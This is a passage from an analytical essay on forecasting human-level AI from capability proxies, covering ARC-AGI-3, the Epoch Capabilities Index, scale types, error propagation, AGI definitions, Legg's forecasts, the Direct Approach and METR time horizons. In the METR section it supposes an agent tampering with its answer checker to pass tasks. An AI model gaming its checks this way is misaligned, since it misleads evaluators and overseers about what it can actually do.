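| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI had already complained about the official set-up in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

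The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, but the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because a person playing a game remembers what they were thinking three moves ago. Astra, running at maximum effort on the Provider Adapter, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, but accepts that Astra has passed people on this measure.

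The AI would not have passed the human players if the score counted money. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempt before bonuses. Chollet's paper allows for other kinds of efficiency, such as computation and energy, so his definition does not settle which comparison to use when judging whether AI has reached the human level.

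ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is generally intelligent. ARC Prize defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but its games cover a narrow range of skills.

### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

Each ARC test was informative for only part of the climb, and scores on one version do not convert into scores on another. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by treating benchmarks of different difficulty as sections of one long ruler. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which assumes that

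score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with ability. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Psychologists use almost the same formula for exam questions, but Ho and colleagues apply it to whole benchmarks because developers often publish only the average score on each one.

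The following table uses four of the paper's estimated abilities and two invented benchmarks, both with a slope of 5:

| Model | Ability | Easy benchmark, D = 1.5 | Hard benchmark, D = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 62% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 79% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 97% | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | almost 100% | 90% |

The easy benchmark separates the two older models well, and the hard one separates the two newer ones. Suppose GPT-4 had taken only the easy test and GPT-5 only the hard one. Scores from the other two models, which took both, would show how much harder the second test is, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 could be placed on the same scale. In practice, a computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which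 covers about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs.

The scores don't determine the zero or the unit of this scale. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. They also stay the same if every ability and difficulty is doubled and every slope is halved. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark to 0 and its slope to 1, while the ECI uses another convention. Ratios of abilities are meaningless because they depend on where the zero is. GPT-5's ability is 1.66 times GPT-4's on the paper's scale, but it would be 1.09 times if 10 were added to both. Differences in ability are meaningful, at least relative to each other. For example, GPT-5 is about six times as far above GPT-4 as GPT-4o is.

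### Half a unit a year

The ability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. This figure hardly depends on any particular benchmark. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the scale a hundred times, the median rate was 0.54. They estimate that better algorithms would add about 0.3 units a year with no increase in training computation, but the estimates range from 0.1 to 0.5.

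Extending the line gives an ability of about 4.4 in October 2028. The paper converts this into a time horizon of 17 weeks, apparently counting all 168 hours of each week. Time horizon is METR's measure of the length of task a model can complete. The forecast assumes that whatever has driven progress will continue at the same pace.

Ho and colleagues tested the method by forecasting the year after September 2024 using only data up to that date. They chose that cut-off as close to the worst case. Reasoning models arrived just after it, so the forecast slightly underestimated progress. The researchers also looked for a change in the growth rate and found one in April 2024, when it rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year.

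Newer index values match the faster growth rate since April 2024. Epoch AI's published tables give GPT-4 125.8 points on the ECI, o1 142.3 and GPT-5 150, so one unit in the paper equals about 23 points. Growth of 0.55 units a year from GPT-5's release in August 2025 would have brought the best model to about 164 by September 2026. The faster rate would have brought it to about 167, which is the score on Epoch AI's page for GPT-6 Astra.

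The choice of which years to include changes the ability forecast for October 2028 by about as much as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The faster rate gives an ability of about 4.8, while a line that includes the sparse data from before 2023 gives about 3.8.

Forecasters might at least be able to use the scale to detect when the rate changes. In simulations, Ho and colleagues usually detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months, but they got false alarms in 38% of simulations without a change. If a real doubling occurred in one period out of ten and the method detected every one, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct.

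### Whether one number is enough

The formula gives each model a single ability, so it works only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Much of the evidence supports this. Among benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single number explains on average 81% of the variation between models. Ho and colleagues also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, which found that two underlying dimensions accounted for most of the variation in scores. One was close to general ability, and Burnham named the other "Claudiness", because models in Anthropic's Claude family tend to be strong at coding and weaker at vision and mathematics. The abilities measured by C-test ONE, which uses none of these benchmarks, also broadly agree with the ECI.

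But a general factor in models could reflect the growth of training runs over time, because the data cover several years in which nearly everything improved. Height and vocabulary correlate strongly among children aged four to fourteen because both grow with age, but height is a poor predictor of vocabulary among ten-year-olds. A stricter test would compare models released in the same month at similar cost. The ten best models in the paper lie within about 0.2 units of each other, so differences in specialisation could easily change their order.

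Some of these differences appear in the data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken. The mix of benchmarks also affects the result. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

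Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, object to treating intelligence as a hidden quantity. They show that models' results on the ARC tests follow a different pattern from their results on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Instead of intelligence, they propose to evaluate generality, which they define as expected performance over a distribution of tasks. They argue that performance on different tasks can correlate because the tasks have overlapping demands, even if no single capacity explains the correlation.

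They are right that a correlation does not establish a single capacity, but a forecaster does not need to establish one. The ECI's ability number is useful if it predicts scores on tests that a model has not taken, whatever causes the correlation. Average performance also has the same problem as Goertzel's measure, because someone has to choose the distribution of tasks.

Models with very different profiles can have the same average, so Dhar and colleagues add a measure of generality, based on how tightly a model's successes cluster on the scale of difficulty. As written, their formula penalises ability. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 10 and nothing beyond has a generality of 0.11, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 20 has 0.04.

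Their doubts carry more weight when the comparison includes people. In the ECI's formula, a higher ability means a higher predicted score on every benchmark. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.4 scored 0.2% on games that ordinary people could complete, while GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% of the original FrontierMath Tier 4 problems, almost none of which those people could solve. No single pair of ability values for the model and the median person can reproduce both results. A forecaster could add human scores to the data and estimate a human ability from them, but including more mathematics would lower the estimate and including more unfamiliar games would raise it.

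## What it takes to turn a score into a date

The simplest forecast from a proxy extends a straight line. If the best system scores θ₀ at time t₀, and the best score rises by g points a year, a system will reach the threshold θ* at

t* = t₀ + (θ* − θ₀)/g.

If the best score is 40 and rises by 5 points a year, a threshold of 60 is four years away. The calculation is easy, but it makes several assumptions about the proxy. Scores from different years have to come from the same reference machine or set of tasks. A point has to mean the same amount at 40 as at 55, or g has no clear meaning. Somebody has to establish where the threshold lies. The scores have to keep tracking general capability in kinds of system that nobody has built yet, growth has to stay steady, and the forecaster has to know the error in each number. None of these five proxies meets all six requirements:

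| | AIQ | Compression | C-test ONE | ARC-AGI-3 | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same yardstick every year | Yes, on a fixed machine | No, the text must be new | Yes, on a fixed language model | Only within one version | Nearly |
| Steps with a meaning | Average reward | Bits | Bits, close to a ratio scale | Order only | Interval scale, if its formula fits |
| Human anchor | None | Guesses of letters | None | Action counts in games | None |
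| Link to general capability | Doubtful | Weak for reasoning models | Broad agreement with the ECI | One kind of task | Strongest of the five |
| Steady growth on record | No | No | No | No, a leap within six months | Since September 2024 |
| Stated error | Sampling error | Distance from a fitted line | Intervals from 51 items | Two set-ups, 37 points apart | 90% intervals |

### The same yardstick every year

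Testers can easily keep using the same BF machine for AIQ or the same language model for C-test ONE, although stronger examinees will eventually need harder items than that model, Qwen3-14B, can certify. Compression scores are harder to compare over time because each generation of models needs a fresh text, which may be easier or harder to predict than the last. Testers would have to run some older models on both texts to link the old scores to the new ones.

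Epoch anchors the ECI to two models rather than to a fixed set of benchmarks. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, explains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet always scores 130 and GPT-5 always 150, and that Epoch places every other model relative to these two. Epoch can therefore add new benchmarks and refit the index without starting a new series. Each refit shifts the other scores a little. GPT-4, for example, moved from 125.8 in one table to 126.2 in a later one. A shift of that size hardly affects a date, but anyone who states a threshold in ECI points has to recalculate it after each refit.

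### Order, distance and ratio

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the comparisons their numbers support. On an ordinal scale only the order is meaningful, as with places in a race, where the winner may have finished a second or an hour before the runner-up. On an interval scale equal differences stand for equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as one from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so a four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre one.

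The dating formula needs an interval scale. Adding 100 to every score changes neither θ* − θ₀ nor g, and doubling every score doubles both, so the date stays the same. The formula doesn't need a true zero, so C-test ONE's apparent ratio scale is more than a forecaster requires.

An ordinal scale, which only ranks systems, is not enough to forecast a date. Suppose the best systems score 1, 2 and 3 in years 1, 2 and 3, and the threshold is 6. At one point a year, the forecast is year 6. If each score n is replaced by 2ⁿ, the systems keep the same order but score 2, 4 and 8, and the threshold becomes 64. The last yearly step was 4 points, so at that rate the remaining 56 points take 14 years and the forecast is year 17. If the tester instead takes base-2 logarithms of the original scores, they become 0, 1 and 1.58, the threshold becomes 2.58, and the forecast is about year 4.7. A forecaster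 who fits an exponential curve to 2, 4 and 8 gets year 6 again, but needs a reason to expect exponential growth on that scale, which the order of the systems does not provide.

Real proxies differ in this way too. Ho and colleagues converted their ability scale, on which the ECI is based, into METR's time horizon. They fitted the conversion on about 60% of the models with known time horizons and checked it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation:

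time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × ability − 4.58).

GPT-5's ability of 2.65 corresponds to about three hours of work, and an ability 0.55 lower, one year earlier on the trend, corresponds to 24 minutes. If ability keeps rising by 0.55 a year, it will reach a threshold of 10,000 minutes, roughly a month of full-time work, in two years, but if the minutes rise by a constant 157 a year, reaching that threshold will take more than sixty years. The historical record favours the first calculation, because ability has risen in a fairly straight line over time, even though the method doesn't use model release dates.

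On any one benchmark, equal gains on the ECI multiply a model's odds of success by the same factor, wherever the model starts. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, adapts its index from the ECI and sets ten points equal to one logit. A gain of one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises an even chance to 73%. This constant factor depends on the S-shaped curve that the statisticians chose. Another curve might fit the existing scores about as well but space the best models differently. A forecaster could fit both curves to see how much the forecast date moves.

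*Messier* (2026) fitted a separate ability scale to results on individual tasks and compared it with the ECI for 74 models. It compared ranks because the two scales draw on different benchmarks, and the rank correlation was 0.84. This supports the ECI's ordering of models but gives little evidence about whether the two scales space models similarly or would produce the same date.

### Links and trends that break

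A forecast concerns systems that do not exist yet, so nobody can check in advance that a proxy will work for them. Compression, for example, tracked benchmark scores closely among base models but seems not to reflect most of the gains from reasoning training.

The ECI is safer because Epoch can add benchmarks that test whatever new models are good or bad at. It also predicts time horizons better than most single benchmarks do. Of the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used, only 18 shared enough models with METR's data for a comparison, and the median benchmark among those explained 62% of the variation in time horizon. SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark, did worse than guessing the average. But time horizon is also a proxy, so a good match between it and the ECI does not establish that either will track the median person's work in law, teaching or management.

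Growth has been less steady than the table's last column makes it look. Epoch AI fitted one line to the record-setting models before reasoning models and another to those since September 2024. The first rises 6 points a year and the second 14. At the start of September 2024, the first line was at 132, with a 90% band of about 5 points on either side. Extended to September 2026, it gives about 145, but GPT-6 Astra scored 167, which the line doesn't reach until 2030.

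The newer line has done well so far. Epoch fitted it to data from 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, and it gave a 90% range of 162 to 171 for the next record model at that date. But the line is fitted to only 13 models, and it can't predict the next change of method any better than the old line predicted reasoning.

### How the errors combine

Epoch calculates its band by resampling the benchmark data 500 times, refitting the line each time, and then adding the usual scatter of models around the line. For 1 January 2027 this gives a score of 170, with a 90% range from 166 to 176. A forecaster can also use the band to find a range of dates for a given score. The upper edge passed 170 in August 2026, and the lower edge, extended at the same pace, will pass 170 around April 2027, so the range of dates for a score of 170 spans about eight months.

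That range treats 170 as exact. A forecast of human-level AI also has to include the error in the threshold. If σ stands for the standard deviation of each quantity and the errors are independent, the error in the date is approximately

σ(t*) = √[ (σ(θ*)/g)² + (σ(θ₀)/g)² + ((θ* − θ₀) × σ(g)/g²)² ].

The first two terms convert errors in points into years. In the third term, an error in the growth rate matters more when the threshold is further away.

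Suppose the best ECI in September 2026 is 167, growth is 15 ± 3 points a year, and the threshold, invented for this example, is 182 ± 10, where each ± is one standard deviation. The gap is 15 points, so the central date is September 2027. The threshold contributes 10/15 = 0.67 years of error and the growth rate contributes 15 × 3/15² = 0.2 years, for a combined error of √(0.67² + 0.2²) = 0.70 years, or a little over eight months. If the error in the threshold follows a bell curve, there is a 7% chance that the threshold is below 167, in which case some system has already crossed it.

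Uncertainty about the current score has little effect on the forecast. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166, a standard deviation of about 2 points, which would add only 0.01 years to the total uncertainty. Halving the error in the growth rate with better trend data would narrow the forecast by only about a week, while halving the error in the threshold would cut the forecast's uncertainty from eight months to less than five.

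The error in the growth rate matters more for distant thresholds. With the same errors as before, the growth rate and the threshold contribute equally to the error in the date when the gap is 50 points, which is more than three years ahead. When the gap is 75 points, the growth rate alone contributes a full year of error. The formula also assumes that growth stays at one rate, known to within a few points a year. If growth fell back to 6 points a year, the 15 points in the hypothetical case would take two and a half years.

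### A continuum without a number

After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered no evidence and no definitions. More accurate benchmark scores would not have settled the disagreement, because Huang had not stated a threshold to compare them with.

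Legg and Hutter later co-authored *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI. The report uses universal intelligence as a continuum that ends at AIXI. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that exceeds large groups of experts on virtually all tasks, but it doesn't assign either a value of Υ. Genewein and colleagues argue that the continuum lets them rely on a large difference between AGI and ASI without setting a precise threshold, and they describe their use of the score as "not literal".

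This is reasonable for a report about possible routes from AGI to ASI, but it gives a forecaster no value for θ*. In the hypothetical case above, moving the threshold by ten points moves the date by eight months.

The report gives several reasons why finding a number would be hard. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training method, scored on average over the model's whole lifetime. A finished model should be compared with an AIXI that has already seen the same training data. The ECI, C-test ONE and ARC-AGI-3 all test finished models, so a threshold on the ECI would date the release of a good enough model, while a threshold on Υ would date the invention of a good enough learning algorithm. The same distinction matters when choosing a human baseline, because a median adult has had decades of training.

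The human level also rises as people get better tools and education. Genewein and colleagues note that, taken to the extreme, humans could match an ASI at any task by first building one. They avoid this by comparing AGI with today's individuals, and ASI with a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A fixed human level gives an earlier date than a rising one. If AI gains 15 points a year, it closes a 15-point gap in 12 months when the human level is fixed, but in 18 months when people with AI tools gain 5 points a year.

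Genewein and colleagues also expect uneven profiles. They think the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks, and that two systems with similar scores on the continuum may be good at largely different things. They mention focusing the score on tasks "of current and future human interest", either by excluding other tasks or by giving them less weight. Excluding other tasks would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. Either change would bring the score closer to what forecasters want, but someone would have to choose the tasks, as with Goertzel's measure.

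### Percentiles of skilled adults

For the level that counts as AGI, Genewein and colleagues refer to "Competent AGI", a term from *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023). That framework grades systems by comparing their performance with people's, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary. An Emerging system equals or somewhat exceeds an unskilled person. A Competent one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert one the 90th and a Virtuoso one the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version, so Deep Blue counts as a narrow Virtuoso.

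The median human and the median skilled adult are different anchors. Most adults cannot write software, so a system needs almost no programming ability to match the median human, but it needs a working programmer's ability to match the median skilled adult. A forecaster who switched between them could move the threshold a long way without noticing.

The levels are also ordinal. If ability follows a bell curve, the step from Competent to Expert is 1.28 standard deviations and the step from Expert to Virtuoso is 1.04, but another distribution would give different sizes. Knowing when AI reached two levels therefore does not determine when it will reach the next. Morris and colleagues did not design the framework to predict such dates, since one of their principles is to focus on the path to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

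The framework's measure of generality is even cruder. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, recounts Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that the framework treats every system as either narrow or general. They propose five levels of generality instead, based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered. More levels describe a system better, but a forecaster still has to decide what share of tasks counts as "most". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to the original framework, adds a list of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

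Economic definitions of AGI use a different threshold. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd considers a definition that requires people to prefer hiring an AI over a human for almost any job, and judges that AI has clearly not met it. Whether an AI meets it depends on the model's reliability and the software around it, as well as its ability.

### Fifty-seven per cent of a well-educated adult

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, went further than the other definitions and published scores. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of human test results, and gave each a weight of 10%:

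| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

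Unlike the ECI, the definition states a threshold for AGI, which is 100%. The totals rose by 30 points in the 2.4 years between the two models. If they kept rising at that rate, the remaining 43 points would take another 3.4 years, and the dating formula would put AGI around January 2029.

Extrapolating each ability separately gives a different answer. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve between the two models. If these three stay where they are while the other seven abilities rise to their maximum, the total stops at 77%, short of AGI. With only two models, neither extrapolation is very reliable, but they show that a total can obscure which abilities determine the date. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% but a zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

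They also acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and that people grading a system by hand may reach different totals. Their 100% is a standard representing someone who has mastered every tested dimension, not a typical person's measured score. Such mastery is more than a college degree implies, so many well-educated adults would presumably fall short. The standard covers human-level cognition, not economic value, so reaching it would not by itself mean that AI could replace most workers.

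A forecaster might still try to anchor the ECI to this threshold. GPT-4 has an ECI of about 126 and a total of 27%, and GPT-5 has 150 and 57%. A straight line through these two points reaches 100% at an ECI of about 184. If the ECI rose 14 points a year from Astra's 167, it would reach that level in late 2027. This is more than a year earlier than the date from extending the same two totals over time, because the ECI has grown faster since GPT-5 than it did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

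The error of an anchor based on two models can't be measured, and the line ignores the three abilities that did not change. But the line predicts that a model with Astra's ECI should score about 78%, which graders could check.

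## Forecasts made from proxies and how they have fared

None of the well-known forecast dates for human-level AI seems to come from an AIQ score, a C-test or another proxy for universal intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes four quantitative methods: expert surveys, prediction platforms, models of computing power and extrapolated trends. None starts from such a proxy. AIQ and C-test ONE have no human score, so a forecaster would have no threshold to extrapolate to. The nearest published forecast starts from prediction loss, which compression tests measure.

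### Shane Legg's date

Legg's own forecast predates the definition he wrote with Hutter. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), a blog post, he wrote that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AI for 2025. After working out his beliefs more carefully, he still considered 2025 the most likely year, but the probability he gave to the 2030s raised his average to 2028. His 90% range ran from 2018 to 2036. TIME reports that he gave a 50% chance by 2028 in a 2011 interview, and that he says he first made the prediction more than two decades ago.

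Legg based the argument in his post on computing power and neuroscience, not on universal intelligence. The speed of the fastest supercomputers had grown exponentially for fifty years, so he concluded that computing power would soon stop being the obstacle. The brain looked to him like a sensible design for a general AI, and experts told him that they would understand its reinforcement learning within ten years. The cortex was the hard part, but he guessed that machine learning would produce something to fill its role within about a decade.

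Legg expected supercomputers to reach about 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020. The fastest machine that year, Japan's Fugaku, reached a little under half that speed, and the American machine Frontier passed the mark in 2022. His guess about the cortex did well if large language models count, although the transformer, the network design they use, did not exist when he listed his candidate methods.

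The main prediction is harder to score. Legg wrote that sceptics would deny human-level AI had arrived when it did, so disagreement in 2026 doesn't count against him. In the comments, Carl Shulman asked how Legg could be 90% confident in an 18-year window when other well-informed people disagreed. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AI gave similar estimates, but conceded that they were probably a biased selection. His date still looks plausible, which isn't true of most forecasts from 2009. But that is why people quote it today, so its plausibility is weak evidence for the method behind it.

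In Patel's interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg has since called the reference machine a free parameter and an "unresolved part of the whole problem". He now finds it most natural to choose one that emphasises the environments people live in. His practical test for AGI is a broad set of cognitive tasks with human scores, followed by a deliberate search for tasks that people can typically do and the machine can't. If the search finds none, he considers the machine an AGI for all practical purposes. This threshold is usable, but it doesn't correspond to a number on any scale, so forecasters can't extrapolate a trend to it.

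The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports a more recent version of Legg's forecast. By minimal AGI, he means a system that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects full AGI, which could also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, to follow three to six years later.

### From prediction loss to a year

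In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) came closest to forecasting the date of human-level AI from a compression score. If a trained expert could not tell a model's work from a person's, even over a long stretch of text, the model could presumably do the task. Their method, the Direct Approach, estimates how low the model's loss would have to be to reach that point, how much computation the training would take, and when developers will have that much computation.

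It relies on a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and training data. DeepMind researchers fitted the best-known one in 2022 and named it after their model Chinchilla:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and L the average loss per token in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The Direct Approach treats this constant as the real unpredictability of human text, and any loss above it as the model's distance from human writing. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, that distance is 0.247 nats per token.

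The excess loss determines how much text an ideal judge would need to tell a model from a human. The judge knows the exact probabilities of both human and model text and updates the odds after every token, so the logarithm of the odds grows by roughly the excess loss with each token. Moving from even odds to 99 to 1 takes 4.6 nats, so the judge would identify Chinchilla after about 4.6/0.247 = 19 tokens. To escape detection over a scientific paper of 7,000 tokens, a model would need an excess loss of at most about 4.6/7,000 = 0.0007.

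Real readers need more text than this judge to reach the same confidence. If an expert needs ten times as much, the paper gives the expert only as much evidence as 700 tokens would give the judge, and an excess of 0.0066 is low enough.

If a developer increases model size and data in the best proportion, the law implies that ten times the training computation cuts the excess by 30%. Doubling the length over which a model escapes detection takes about 90 times the computation.

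To get a year, a forecaster needs a growth rate. Sarma and colleagues report that the computation used to train the leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year. The table below assumes fivefold growth from 10²⁵ operations in 2023 and leaves out better algorithms:

| Text an expert needs, compared with the ideal judge | Allowed excess loss | Training operations | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.0007 | 3.5 × 10⁴⁰ | 2045 |
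| 10 times as much | 0.0066 | 10³⁴ | 2036 |
| 50 times as much | 0.033 | 3 × 10²⁹ | 2029 |

The three dates are 16 years apart, and they differ only in how perceptive the reader is.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* is a calculator for the method that replaces single guesses with ranges. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, its default settings gave a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050, with 2036 as the median year. Transformative AI here means systems with dramatic effects on science and economic growth. The middle row of the table also gives 2036, but this is a coincidence, because Epoch also allowed for better algorithms. Epoch said the output illustrated what well-informed extrapolation would predict, and was not its authors' considered view.

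### An upper bound and its floor

Barnett and Besiroglu proposed the Direct Approach to find an upper bound on the computation needed. A model that passes for a human expert can do the expert's task, but a model could also do the task well in a style that any reader would recognise as artificial. The real requirement may therefore be much lower. The method gives a value that θ* in the dating formula should not exceed, so the year it produces is closer to a latest date than to a best guess.

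Even as an upper bound, the forecast depends on the constant 1.69. A reader who commented on *A proposed method for forecasting AI* objected that this is only the loss that one architecture, with one kind of training and data, would approach in the limit. It need not equal the unpredictability of human text, and it is even weaker evidence of what human-level ability requires. If the true figure were 1.66, a model with unlimited computation would still be 0.03 nats per token away from human text, and an ideal judge would identify it after about 150 tokens. No amount of computation would then reach the first two rows of the table. This objection seems right to me. The method needs the constant to within a fraction of a per cent, and researchers can only estimate it by extrapolating from models with much higher loss.

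A paper's text also omits most of the research behind it. A model that imitated papers perfectly could report plausible measurements from an experiment it never ran, and the expert would discover this only by repeating the experiment. An early write-up, *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, acknowledged such risks and called the framework very speculative.

One test of the method compared its output with people's direct answers. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked superforecasters (people with strong records on short-term questions) and subject experts about some of the quantities the model uses. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the organisers asked about that outcome directly, the superforecasters gave 3.75%. The experts' figures were 65% and 16%. Either the forecasters did not believe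 that enough computation leads to transformative AI, or they had never worked out what their own numbers implied, and more accurate inputs would not show which explanation is right.

The median year is still a decade away, so nobody can score the forecast yet. But its starting point is now dated, because much of the progress since 2023 has come from reasoning training, which hardly changes a model's loss on ordinary text. Reasoning is another way to do the work with less training computation than perfect imitation would take. That is consistent with an upper bound but makes it looser, and a loose bound is little help in predicting when the threshold will be reached.

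### How METR measures task length

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a proxy called the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) describes the original 2025 study, in which METR tested 28 models on 170 tasks from three collections. The first has 66 small steps of ordinary software work, the second has larger problems in cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning, and the third has research engineering problems that take an expert about eight hours.

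METR then fits σ, the S-shaped function that the ECI also uses, to each model's successes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here p is the chance of success, t the time the task takes a human, h the model's time horizon, and β the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, p is 50%. Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours, and each doubling of task length divides its odds of success by 1.8. It then succeeds on 76% of one-hour tasks, 64% of two-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks. It reaches 80% only on tasks of about 47 minutes or less, so a four-hour horizon does not mean the model can reliably do four-hour tasks.

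Among frontier models released since 2019, the horizon grew almost exponentially with release date, doubling about every seven months. METR predicted that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month.

METR's January 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1, gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days over the whole series. GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes, GPT-5's was 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's was 320 minutes. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical modelling, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so it delays a forecast date by about a month at the recent pace.

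How testers score cheating can matter more. An agent might tamper with the program that checks its answer instead of solving the problem. Suppose the model honestly solves 40% of eight-hour tasks, passes another 20% by cheating, and fails the rest. With the same steepness as before, its horizon is five hours if cheating counts as failure, eight if the tester drops those runs, and almost thirteen if cheating counts as success. The gap between five and thirteen hours equals about four months of progress at the 89-day pace and more than nine months at the seven-month pace.

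The measure also has a ceiling. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Each estimate is the task length at which a model is expected to fail half the time. If the collection has few tasks that long, the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the fitted curve.

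If the trend is extended from Opus 4.6, the date when a model can do a month of full-time work depends heavily on the doubling time. A month of such work is about 167 hours, 3.8 doublings above 12 hours. With a doubling time of 89 days, a model would reach 167 hours in January 2027. With four months, close to several estimates from 2026, it would take until May 2027, and with the original seven months, until spring 2028. Even the latest of these dates is earlier than METR's first prediction required.

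None of these dates is a date for human-level AI, because the tasks come mainly from software and half of the attempts fail. Sarma and colleagues also describe a METR experiment from early 2025, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools on their own projects but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the result is still a reason not to treat a horizon on self-contained tasks as the amount of ordinary work a model can take over.

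### The sigmoid alternative

Ge and colleagues argue that METR's data fit a plateau at least as well as exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 frontier models. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first, is steepest at its inflection point, halfway up, and then levels off. METR had also tried a sigmoid and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues placed it on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

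The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential curve, which correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But the sigmoid was fitted to minimise errors in minutes, whereas METR's curve was fitted to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon. The error in minutes depends almost entirely on the newest models: a 50% miss on a four-minute horizon adds 4 to the sum of squares, and a 10% miss on a 160-minute horizon adds 256. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they measured the fit on the same models they had used to draw the curve.

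Their second model explains why a plateau might come. It multiplies two sigmoids, one for the base model and one for reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

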